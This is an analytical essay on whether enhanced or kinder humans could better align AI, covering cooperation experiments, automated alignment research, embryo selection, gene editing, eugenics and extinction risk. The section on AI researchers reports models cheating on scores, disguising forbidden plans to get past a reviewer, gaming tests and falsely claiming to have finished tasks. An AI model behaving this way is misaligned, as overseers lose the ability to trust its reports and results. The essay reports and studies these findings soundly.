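Economists have tested whether more intelligent people cooperate more when each has a reason to cheat. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) recruited 792 people, mostly students at a British university, to play several games. The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other 12. After each round, there was a 75% chance that the same pairs would play again. Otherwise, everyone changed partners. The session lasted 45 minutes.

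Two days earlier, the participants had taken a test of abstract reasoning. The experimenters put high scorers together in some sessions and low scorers in others, without telling them why. Both groups cooperated about equally often in the first few games, but eventually the high scorers were cooperating 80% to 90% of the time and the low scorers only about 40%.

The payoffs help to explain the result. A pair plays four rounds on average. Over four rounds, someone who cooperates until the other player defects earns 192 points with a partner who does the same, while someone who always defects earns only 125 from that partner. Against a constant defector, the cooperator earns 87 points and another defector earns 100. Cooperating therefore earns more if more than about one partner in six is also willing to cooperate. But a player has to give up two extra points now to avoid losing 23 points in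 each later round. Low scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated. The groups coordinated about equally well in two other games that didn't offer this short-term gain.

More intelligent people weren't simply nicer. The more and less intelligent groups gave similar answers when the experimenters asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt good. Both groups usually cooperated little when the chance of another round was only 50%. By the same calculation, cooperating at those odds benefits a player only if at least 38% of partners are willing to cooperate.

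Proto and colleagues also grouped people by personality. Agreeable groups started out cooperating about 10 percentage points more often than disagreeable ones, but the difference mostly disappeared by the end. Conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because cautious people didn't want to risk cooperating alone. If kindness matters in such games, it seems to matter mainly before people have learned what to expect from each other.

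In ordinary life, people of different abilities deal with each other. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used the same game with 214 participants in Heidelberg to compare mixed groups with groups separated by ability. During the first 20 games, low scorers on their own cooperated about 22 percentage points less than mixed groups, and high scorers on their own about 10 points more. Mixing raised cooperation overall, because low scorers learned from high scorers. But high scorers in mixed groups became less likely to cooperate again after a partner had defected.

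In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players how intelligent they and their partners were reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players had less trust in less intelligent partners. The same problem might arise if only some countries enhanced their citizens.

These experiments are weak evidence about how AI companies or governments would behave. The high scorers did better only after practice with many partners, but the first race to superintelligence may also be the last. Players saw immediately what their partner had done, whereas a company can train a model in secret. Intelligence also made little difference in the laboratory when another round was unlikely, as it would be if the winner of a race could dominate everyone else. The high scorers in Heidelberg had IQs of about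 102 to 127. The people who run AI companies are probably already in that range or above it, and the results don't show that more intelligence would make them cooperate more.

### Whether the designers need to be kinder

If researchers solved the technical problem, the outcome would depend on who chose the AI's goals. The forum commenter who imagined a world state raising intelligence for a million years also worried about this, and thought there was a good chance that power would go to whoever happened to be in the right place, such as the head of a government or the board of a company. The loss might be 20% or 30% of the value of the future, or the result far worse than nothing.

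Another participant questioned whether the designers would need to be selfless. The universe is so large, this person argued, that an AI could satisfy the selfish wants of everyone now alive with less than 1% of one galaxy. Even a selfish person would then have no selfish reason to make the rest of the future worse for others, so if people wasted it, selfishness probably wouldn't be the cause.

The figures support this reply as far as greed is concerned. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses. If eight billion people divided its output equally, each would have more than 2,000 times as much energy as all of humanity uses now. Somebody who owned a galaxy and cared even slightly about other people could make them all rich by giving away a tiny fraction of it.

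But some selfish wants grow with the number of people available. A ruler who wants everyone to obey him wouldn't be satisfied with a billion subjects if he could have a trillion. Someone who enjoys revenge might want to punish his enemies' descendants forever. Many people also want to rank above others, and only one person can be the most powerful, however many galaxies there are. An AI that faithfully served such people could do terrible things with resources they didn't need.

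AI designers would probably need ordinary decency and a lack of cruelty more than exceptional kindness. Millions of people alive today already meet that standard. Yudkowsky and Soares think people have some chance of telling who is actually kind and who is somewhat sociopathic. For a team of enhanced researchers, they recommend choosing members who are visibly altruistic from the start, increasing their intelligence slowly, and designing the institution's incentives well. They accept that it's reasonable to worry about such a team seizing power.

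Choosing kind people to align AI would be hard, because a callous person who wanted the job would have good reason to act kindly. Nobody has ever held that much power, so there's no record of how apparently kind people behave once they have it. A gentler population would contain fewer bad candidates, but the most ruthless could still be the ones who tried hardest to get the job. Requiring several independent groups to agree before anyone changed an AI's goals would protect against this, and it doesn't depend on evolution.

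Kindness could also affect how much risk people take before alignment is solved. Suppose a 70-year-old executive believes that superintelligence has a 30% chance of killing everyone and a 70% chance of curing ageing. If he thinks only of himself, he might take the gamble, since he has few years left to lose. If he cared as much about his employees' children as about himself, he'd be more willing to wait. But compassion can also make people hurry, because people are dying now of diseases that an aligned AI might cure.

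### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI systems may do most of the alignment research, rather than us or our descendants. A leading proposal is to hand the work over to them step by step, with each generation of AI helping to align the next.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of this idea at Anthropic, an AI company, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small AI models, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five copies worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again. The rules forbade using test questions or having the small model imitate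 a more capable one.

On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{score before}}$$

If a model told the truth 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method scored 0.5, because it had closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues then took the geometric mean over three to five tests. A method that failed to improve any one test scored zero overall, so the AI couldn't get a high score by doing well on only one.

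For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the AI researchers had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, the methods didn't eliminate the problems. When Chen and colleagues tested which parts of their system mattered, the full version achieved less than a third of the possible improvement on flattery.

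They also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The humans proposed ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the AI a human idea to start from didn't improve its results, which suggests experienced researchers had little to add to this kind of search. The AI cost about $4 an hour, and the humans were paid $150.

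The contest was uneven. The humans couldn't test or revise their ideas before submitting them, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which must have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They also note that researchers at the leading companies might have done better with more time and resources.

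In a smaller trial that was closer to the proposal itself, Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the score covers only the ten problems, and the two models were almost equally capable, so the trial doesn't show that an AI could align a much more intelligent one.

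Some of the AIs doing the research cheated. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods reported as best came from cheating. An AI that tried harder to avoid detection might have been more successful.

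All of this was trial and error on problems that somebody already knew how to measure. It's good evidence that part of alignment needs less human genius than pessimists feared. For the rest, Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve what the best humans can't would have to be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check its answer.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute make a related objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which applies even if the AI is trying to help. They point out that somebody still has to decide whether the results, taken together, show that the next system is safe. Nobody can test this directly without giving a possibly misaligned AI the chance to do serious harm. If developers train AIs to produce research that humans approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend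 to be ones humans don't notice.

Current models already give some cause for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. People can catch such behaviour fairly easily when they know that the task is impossible, but it's much harder when they don't know whether a solution exists.

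Combining sound studies can also mislead us. Suppose we at first think a new AI is as likely to be plotting against us as not, and ten studies each give results that are three times as likely if it's safe as if it's plotting. If the studies are independent, the odds in favour of safety are $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to one. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and after reading them we still think there's a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the results are no evidence either way. The risk is then about 5%. AI researchers that share the same training are especially likely to share an assumption like this, and they could produce a thousand such studies as easily as ten.

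More capable people might be most useful as judges of research done by AI systems. They might notice a shared assumption, or follow an argument too complicated for anyone alive now. But the AI systems will be improving too, and people whose intelligence rose by a fraction of an IQ point per generation could never keep up.

Automated research faces the same problem with the ratio $a/c$ as more capable humans do. An AI that can run thousands of experiments is most useful where success is easy to measure, and it's usually easier to measure whether a system has become more capable than whether it has become safer. Chen and colleagues worry that, for this reason, alignment could improve more slowly than capability. If so, handing research over to AI would make $c$ larger than $a$, which raises the risk in the model.

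## Deliberate selection and gene editing as a faster route

People who think human biology still has room to improve seldom want to wait for natural selection. Ancient DNA suggests that natural selection raised inherited intelligence by only about 0.02 IQ points per generation, and in several rich countries selection now seems to be lowering it slightly. Parents who choose between embryos set the direction themselves, and one round of choosing could add a few points. The If Anyone Builds It reading list for biotechnologists covers embryo selection, gene editing and brain implants, all of which would be faster than natural selection.

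### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer one of the embryos to the womb. Clinics have long tested embryos for extra chromosomes and single-gene diseases. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that laboratories can now also read most of an embryo's genome cheaply from a single cell. This lets them give each embryo a polygenic score for height or intelligence, and parents can pick the embryo with the highest score.

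To work out the expected gain, suppose the couple have ten embryos and the score explains 10% of the variance in IQ.

1. Across the whole population, predicted IQs have an SD of $\sqrt{0.10} \times 15$, or 4.7 points.
2. Embryos from the same parents differ less than strangers do. Half of a score's variance lies between families, where parents can't use it, and half lies within them. The SD among the ten embryos is therefore $\sqrt{0.10/2} \times 15$, or 3.4 points.
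3. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean.

The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is then

$$1.54 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.10}{2}} \times 15 \approx 5 \text{ IQ points}$$

The 10% has to come from direct genetic effects, because the embryos all have the same parents and the same home. If the score's association with IQ shrinks by a fifth within families, the gain shrinks by a fifth too, to about 4 points. Here are the gains for other scores and other numbers of embryos:

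| Variance in IQ that the score explains | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 50% (every additive variant, at a heritability of 0.5) | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Having more embryos to choose from soon adds little. More accurate genetic scores help more, but even with perfect knowledge of every additive variant, selecting the best of ten embryos would gain only 11.5 points.

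Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) were the first to test such estimates with real genomes, in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*. They simulated embryos by combining the DNA of real people and found that choosing the embryo with the highest score out of five would add about 2.5 IQ points, using the genetic scores available then. They also studied families with an average of ten children whose adult heights were known. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the families.

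Individual results for intelligence would vary just as much. With the 10% score, the chosen child would have about a 65% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen sibling from the same batch, compared with 50% if the parents had picked at random. Ten embryos is also optimistic, since five is typical for one round of IVF, older mothers produce fewer, and many healthy-looking embryos never lead to a birth. If each of ten embryos had a 50% chance of becoming a baby and the couple tried them in order of score, the expected gain would fall from about 5 points to just under 4.

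Estimates of the ceiling differ mainly because of the tests behind them. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical blog post, puts the gain from choosing among ten embryos at 6 points at most, because common variants explained 14% of the variation in test scores within families. It adds that the same person's scores a month apart differ by 8 points on average. But the 14% comes partly from short, noisy tests. If their reliability was about 0.6, like that of the UK Biobank test, the ceiling rises to about 8 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis, gives 9 points because it assumes that common variants explain a third of the variation.

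### What the companies claim

Several companies already sell embryo screening. Stein (2026), in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, reports that Herasight screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by an advocate, says Heliospect could offer a gain of 3 to 7 IQ points.

The boldest claim comes from Nucleus Genomics, whose investors include Peter Thiel's Founders Fund. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company's founder announced in September 2026 that its new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". That figure is the expected gap between the best and the worst of ten embryos. Without selection, parents could expect an average embryo, and the company's own whitepaper puts the gain over that at about 7 points.

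The 7 points follow from the company's claim that, after a correction for the test's reliability, the score explains 19% of the variation in ability between siblings. Without the correction the figure would be about 11%, below the 14% ceiling, so the claim could be true, but it comes from the company itself. Even if it's right, the top-scoring embryo of ten would be the most intelligent only about a quarter of the time. A week before the launch, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal.

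A gain of 5 points matters more at the extremes. If everyone in a population gained 5 points, the share with an IQ of at least 145 would rise from one in 740 to about one in 260. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* quotes Stephen Hsu, who co-founded the testing company Genomic Prediction, on the appeal of tripling a child's chance of admission to MIT. Not every family can triple that chance, because MIT has a fixed number of places. Alignment research has no such limit, so a population with three times as many exceptionally able people might be better at it.

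Few people conceive by IVF, though. If 3% of children gained 5 points, the average would rise by only 0.15 points. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) concluded that embryo selection alone might have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years.

Larger effects could build up over generations, because the chosen children would pass on their variants. If everyone picked the best of ten for ten generations, the nominal gain would be 50 points in 280 years. That assumes a variant does the same thing in a parent as in a child. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* describes a UK Biobank analysis that found a correlation of −0.59 between variants' direct effects on cognitive scores and their apparent effects through parents. If the correlation is real, the variants that make a girl cleverer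 would later make her home slightly worse for her children's scores. The post suggests that unexplained errors in the data are a more likely explanation, but such errors would also be a reason not to rely on the scores for ten generations.

### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Most of those 280 years would go on waiting for children to grow up and have children of their own. In 2009 Carl Shulman described a way to skip the wait, now called iterated embryo selection:

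1. Read the DNA of a batch of embryos and keep the best.
2. Grow stem cells from the best embryos and turn the cells into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine eggs from one family line with sperm from another to make new embryos.
4. Repeat, and implant an embryo only at the end.

Selecting over several rounds takes far fewer embryos than selecting once from a single large batch. To gain 15 IQ points in one round with the 10% score, a couple would need roughly 150,000 embryos to find one 4.5 SDs above its siblings' average. Three rounds could produce the same gain with 70 embryos. Four unrelated couples would make ten embryos each, and the best from each couple would supply the eggs and sperm for two crosses, each producing ten more. The best embryo from each cross would then be used to produce a final ten. Each round would add about 5 points. If a round took six months, all three would take 18 months,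 compared with 84 years for three ordinary generations.

According to *iterated embryo selection*, an entry in a forum's encyclopedia, the method could in theory raise a trait by several SDs. But the prediction becomes less reliable with each round. Ten rounds would add a nominal 52 points and move the embryo's score 11 SDs above the population average, higher than any living person's. Scores contain errors, so repeated selection accumulates variants that the score overrates along with those that help. Each round also reshuffles the chromosomes, which gradually separates markers from the helpful variants they used to sit next to.

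The method doesn't work in humans yet, because nobody can reliably turn human stem cells into eggs and sperm. In 2016 Orie Hikabe and colleagues grew mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in a dish and got healthy pups, but only a few per cent of the embryos survived to birth. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University put nuclei from human skin cells into donated eggs and made the eggs discard about half of their chromosomes. About 9% of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and all the embryos had chromosomal abnormalities. Each attempt also uses up a donated egg, so the technique wouldn't supply the large numbers of eggs that repeated selection needs.

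Even if the method worked, it might not help with AI. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), a post by the institute where Shulman had been a research fellow, said the method might be the only way, apart from copying brains onto computers, to raise human intelligence enough to change the odds of safe AI. MIRI couldn't tell whether it would improve or worsen those odds, partly because a large workforce can divide up AI development in general more easily than work on safe AI.

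The philosopher Robert Sparrow calls the process "in vitro eugenics" in a paper quoted in the forum post *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*. He notes that scientists could breed several human generations without anybody being born. If a child did result, its genetic parents would only ever have been embryos. That child would also be the first real test of whether the selection had worked, and the result would come some 20 years too late to change the selection.

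### Editing many variants

Selection can only use combinations that turn up by chance, whereas editing can change chosen variants directly. In CRISPR editing, a guide molecule leads an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts or alters. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited to try to make them immune to HIV. The announcement caused an international outcry, and China imprisoned him. Regulators in Britain and the United States have since approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle-cell disease, but it changes only blood cells, so patients don't pass the edit on to their children.

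In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) modelled what would happen if doctors could edit many genetic variants in an embryo. They assumed, for illustration, that the variants found by genome-wide association studies cause the diseases associated with them. Editing the ten most useful variants for each disease would cut the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%, of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%, and of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%. The risk of depression would fall only from 15% to 9%.

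The size of the effect depends on what people already carry. If a fraction $p$ of copies in the population are the better version, and each better copy adds $a$ to a trait, editing one site in an average person adds

$$2(1-p)a$$

A few rare variants protect strongly against heart disease, and almost everybody lacks them. But the known common variants for intelligence have tiny effects. If 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, each copy changed to the better version adds about 0.15 IQ points, so an editor would have to change 100 copies to gain 15 points.

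Nobody can safely make that many changes in an embryo. Visscher and colleagues say that engineered forms of CRISPR have made dozens of separate edits, but each extra edit adds another chance of a mistake. If each of 100 edits had a 1% chance of causing an unwanted change elsewhere in the genome, 63% of embryos would have at least one. Researchers also don't know which variants to change. Some variants are linked to a trait only because they sit near the variant that causes it. Selecting for them still works, because embryos usually inherit the two together, but editing them does nothing. If half of the 100 edits were wrong in this way, the gain would be 7.5 points instead of 15. Nobody can predict how new combinations of variants affect development either, so an embryo with many simultaneous changes might not survive.

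Visscher and colleagues think it might become technically possible to edit tens or hundreds of variants for common diseases in about 30 years. An advocate's survey, *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, describes several routes to large genetic changes as plausible within two decades. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* quotes Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection, as saying that editing many variants "may be quite a few years away".

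If Anyone Builds It also lists a 2023 analysis arguing that adults might be able to have their own brains edited, which would avoid waiting for children to grow up. But the gene-editing tool would have to reach billions of brain cells without harming them. Many of the relevant variants also probably act while the brain is forming, so changing them in an adult might do very little.

### Whether enhanced people would be harder to align than AI

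Beren Millidge argues against relying on enhanced humans in his November 2025 essay *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*. He estimates that combining laboratory-made eggs and sperm, embryo selection, gene editing and artificial wombs on a large scale is 15 to 30 years away. The children would then need at least 20 years to grow up, and more time to solve any problems. He expects the whole route to take at least 40 to 50 years, even if everyone works as fast as possible.

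At a very rough $100,000 per child, producing ten million enhanced people a year would cost a trillion dollars annually, about what companies are spending on AI data centres. Society would soon depend on these people, and Millidge thinks it would have fewer means of checking their values than it has with AI. Developers can pause an AI, restore an earlier version, run thousands of experiments on it and read much of its reasoning. None of this is possible with people, and an experiment on how genes affect character takes 20 years. Developers can also copy a well-aligned AI exactly, while each enhanced child would turn out differently. Millidge asks what anyone could do if a tenth of a batch grew up to be brilliant sociopaths, since nobody could decently get rid of them the way developers can delete a bad AI.

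The forum post *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* replies that enhanced humans would start much closer to what we want, mainly because similar beings tend to have similar values. Our idea of good values comes from how humans have turned out, so making another human in nearly the same way is a sensible way to get good values again. The post adds that people have long experience of raising children, and that voters and politicians can imagine a million Einsteins much better than a million AIs. Change would come slowly enough to think about each step, and the enhanced people would grow up in many different families and countries instead of belonging to one company.

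One commenter on the post wouldn't mind if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the other 99% could restrain them. By contrast, a single dangerous AI might copy itself faster than anyone could respond.

Millidge is right that people would have far less control over enhanced humans than over AI, but control matters most when something would behave badly without it. Parents can't read their children's minds or return them to an earlier state, yet most children grow up to be decent. Millidge answers that language models have already learned human morals well from text. They have learned what people consider right, but a model could explain this without caring about it, as a clever sociopath can.

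The argument from similarity is convincing for small changes. If selection produced more people with an IQ of 150, we'd have little reason to expect strange values, because such people already exist and have ordinary human motives. The argument gets weaker as the changes get larger, and nobody has evidence about a person 50 points beyond the present range. The post also concedes that enhanced humans might kill everyone else. It calls this outcome very bad but "still a human future", a distinction that may matter little to people who weren't enhanced.

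Ten million enhanced people a year would end up running society, but a few hundred enhanced alignment researchers wouldn't have to, and others could watch them more easily. Millidge's objections about dependence therefore apply much less to this smaller plan, though his timetable still applies in full.

### Selecting for character

The same formula can estimate the gain from selecting embryos for kindness, using a score for agreeableness. If the score explained 3% of the variation, as one did in an earlier study, the highest-scoring of ten embryos would be about 0.19 SD more agreeable than average, a difference few friends would notice. Scores for other behaviour aren't much better. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* cites a study in which common variants explained an average of only 6% of the variation in children's behaviour.

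Selecting for two traits at once also reduces the gain in each. If the traits are unrelated and parents weight them equally, each gain falls by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the same ten embryos would give about 3.7 IQ points and 0.13 SD of agreeableness. With five such traits, the gain in IQ would be just over 2 points.

Better scores wouldn't settle who should choose which traits to select for. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening*, a paper on regulation, lists criminality among the traits that researchers have built scores for, and it's easy to imagine a government taking an interest in that score. A government might also prefer agreeable citizens because they cause less trouble, and then select for obedience while claiming to select for kindness.

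Leaving the choice to parents avoids that danger but creates another. Parents mostly want their own child to do well, and a very generous child may give away advantages that a more selfish one would keep. Parents who want a kinder society could therefore still choose the more competitive embryo. If a project instead used iterated selection or editing to produce a team of alignment researchers, its founders would make the choice, and they would have to decide what counts as humane before anyone wiser existed to correct them.

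Parents may not even have a neutral standard to use. Sparrow's *A not so new eugenics* points out that it isn't clear we have good reason to prefer the virtues that go with our present character to those enhanced people might have. Someone could accept that and still want to rule out cruelty, but parents could still disagree about many other traits.

### The history of eugenics

Governments have tried to control human breeding before. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 and hoped to persuade able people to have more children. His followers soon turned to force. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and in 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, whom the state called feeble-minded. Her school reports were ordinary, and officials had locked her up after she was raped and became pregnant. American states sterilised more than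 60,000 people. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 and then murdered at least 200,000 disabled people. Sweden, a democracy, continued its sterilisation programme into the 1970s.

These policies were also nearly useless for their stated purpose. Even if a state had accurately identified the 1% of people with the lowest IQs and stopped them all from having children, the next generation's average IQ would have risen by about 0.2 points, assuming a heritability of 0.5. In practice, officials couldn't identify these people accurately, and often sterilised people for being poor, foreign or sexually active.

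Defenders of embryo selection reply that past eugenics was wrong because it was coercive. A couple who choose one of their own embryos don't stop anybody else from having children, and some philosophers call this "liberal eugenics" to mark the difference. The difference is real, but it depends on parents remaining free to choose. If insurers charged more for children whose parents hadn't screened, or schools began to expect screening, few parents would feel able to refuse. Many disabled people also object that selecting against their conditions implies that the world would be better without people like them.

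The safeguard of consent would matter more in a plan to breed researchers who could save the world than in a private clinic. Anyone who believes that human survival depends on producing more able people has a strong motive to override the wishes of parents and children, and eugenicists also thought they were preventing a disaster.

### Safety, consent and inequality

Professional bodies don't think embryo selection is ready even for disease. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics shouldn't use polygenic screening yet, as Freedom Bunker reports. The benefits are hard to demonstrate. A 2026 study of breast cancer risk, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, compared the embryo that would have been picked by genetic score with the one picked by the usual quality grade. The two typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in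 score ranking, and nobody knows whether that would change a child's health.

Parents who select for intelligence may also select for a higher risk of anorexia and autism, which Carmi Lab mentions are genetically correlated with higher IQ. The woman also has to go through IVF, which is uncomfortable and expensive and carries some risk. A couple who need IVF anyway lose little by looking at the scores, but a fertile couple would be going through it for an expected gain of a few IQ points.

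*Gene Therapy for Cardiovascular Disease*, a medical review, points out that future children can't consent to inherited edits. Defenders answer that no child consents to its genes, and that parents make irreversible choices for their children all the time. Defenders of embryo selection can also appeal to the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. If the parents had chosen another embryo, this child would never have existed, so it's hard to say that the choice harmed her unless her life isn't worth living. That reply doesn't apply to editing, because the same embryo could have grown up without the edits, so someone who suffers from an off-target mutation has a legitimate complaint against the people who caused it.

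Access would probably be unequal at first. If one group of families gained 5 points in each of four generations and married only among themselves, they would end up 20 points ahead of everyone else, on top of any advantage that money already gave them. The scores also work considerably worse for people without European ancestry, who would therefore benefit less even at the same price. Visscher and colleagues find that editing could deepen health inequalities in the same way, and argue that decisions about it should consider communities and society as well as the family concerned.

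In the comments on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a supporter of these technologies predicts that people would fall along a broad continuum instead of splitting into two castes. Clinics would adopt new methods gradually, older versions would spread while newer ones appeared, and parents would want different things. Because genes only partly determine intelligence, children from different groups would still overlap a great deal. The same commenter expects the technology to become cheap, and another suggests making it a public good. Free access would do most to prevent a hereditary elite, but a government that paid for it would have to decide which traits to cover.

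## What waiting would cost and whether it is possible

However people became better at aligning AI, somebody would have to stop anyone from building superintelligence in the meantime. Millidge allows roughly fifty years for genetic enhancement. That's less than two generations, so natural selection would change almost nothing. Natural selection would need something like 5,000 years, or about 180 generations. The version of the argument that relies on new mutations needs about a million years, or 36,000 generations.

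### The chance of surviving that long

If the yearly risk of extinction is $\mu$ and never changes, the chance of surviving $t$ years is

$$e^{-\mu t}$$

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this formula to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the risk had been one in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. They think it's probably below one in 87,000, and the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* suggests a figure below one in 870,000. A species that had died out couldn't do this calculation, so the record might make humans look safer than they are. In the simplest model of that bias, though, correcting for it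 raises the limits by less than a factor of two.

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, one of the study's authors, puts the risk of human extinction from natural causes at about one in a million a year. At that rate, humanity would have a 0.5% chance of dying out within 5,000 years and a 63% chance within a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a median lifespan of 620,000 years for earlier hominin species, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Some of those species may have ended by evolving into another, which is what people who want to wait hope for.

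Human-made extinction risks are probably much larger than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everybody, the risk of extinction that year was at least one in 3,000, hundreds of times the natural risk.

Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes at one in six over the next century. Such catastrophes include extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that never ends. If the risk stayed at one in six every century, the chance of getting through 5,000 years without one would be $(5/6)^{50}$, or about one in 9,000.

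But AI accounts for more than half of that one in six, and a successful ban would remove that share. According to McAleese, Ord puts the chance of a catastrophe this century at one in ten from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, and one in 30 and one in 50 from two other groups of human-made dangers. He gives nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage only about one in 1,000 each. Without AI, the technological risks come to about 8% a century, and the chance of getting through 5,000 years rises to about one in 65.

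These figures are judgements, and many people think they're too high. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that Ord gives too little evidence for the risk from engineered pandemics. It's also very hard to kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 paper, points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) put it at 1%. Both figures include the risk from AI.

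The table gives the chance of a catastrophe during each delay if the risk stays constant.

| Assumed risk | 50 years | 5,000 years | A million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only, one in a million a year | 0.005% | 0.5% | 63% |
| Natural, nuclear and environmental, 0.31% a century | 0.16% | 14% | almost certain |
| Superforecasters, rounded to 1% a century | 0.5% | 39% | almost certain |
| Ord's technological risks without AI, 8% a century | 4% | 98.5% | almost certain |
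| Ord's total, one in six a century | 9% | 99.99% | almost certain |

The risk is unlikely to stay constant, and a world able to forbid AI might also reduce several of these dangers. An authority that could inspect every data centre could also inspect laboratories that work on dangerous viruses, although those are much easier to hide. Countries that trusted each other enough to give up AI might also give up most of their nuclear weapons. Even natural risk could fall, since NASA showed in 2022 that a spacecraft can change an asteroid's orbit. If people cut natural risk to a tenth of Ord's figure, the chance of a natural disaster ending humanity within a million years would be about 10%.

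For a 90% chance of getting through 5,000 years, the average risk would have to fall to about 0.2% a century, a fortieth of Ord's estimate for technologies other than AI. Banning only AI wouldn't achieve that. McAleese thinks wars and natural disasters are rare enough to allow a delay of 1,000 years, but that even hundreds of years would be unwise if other dangerous technologies kept advancing. He would therefore slow all of them down while speeding up protective research.

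### When another year stops being worth it

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which Binder published in 2021, weighs the danger of waiting against the danger of launching too early. Suppose a successful launch ends all other risks. Let $h$ be the yearly risk while people wait and $p(t)$ the chance that an AI launched in year $t$ causes a catastrophe. The chance that everything goes well is then

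$$e^{-ht}\,\bigl(1-p(t)\bigr)$$

People should keep waiting as long as another year of research raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than $h$. On McAleese's guesses, the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a percentage point a year. People should then wait nearly the full 50 years it would take to reach zero, because a risk of 8% a century makes $h$ less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. If research instead halved the launch risk every 20 years, the best time to launch would be after about 90 years, when the launch risk would be about 2%.

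Neither case gives a reason to wait for evolution. Waiting would make sense only if people today stopped making progress in their research while the danger was still high.

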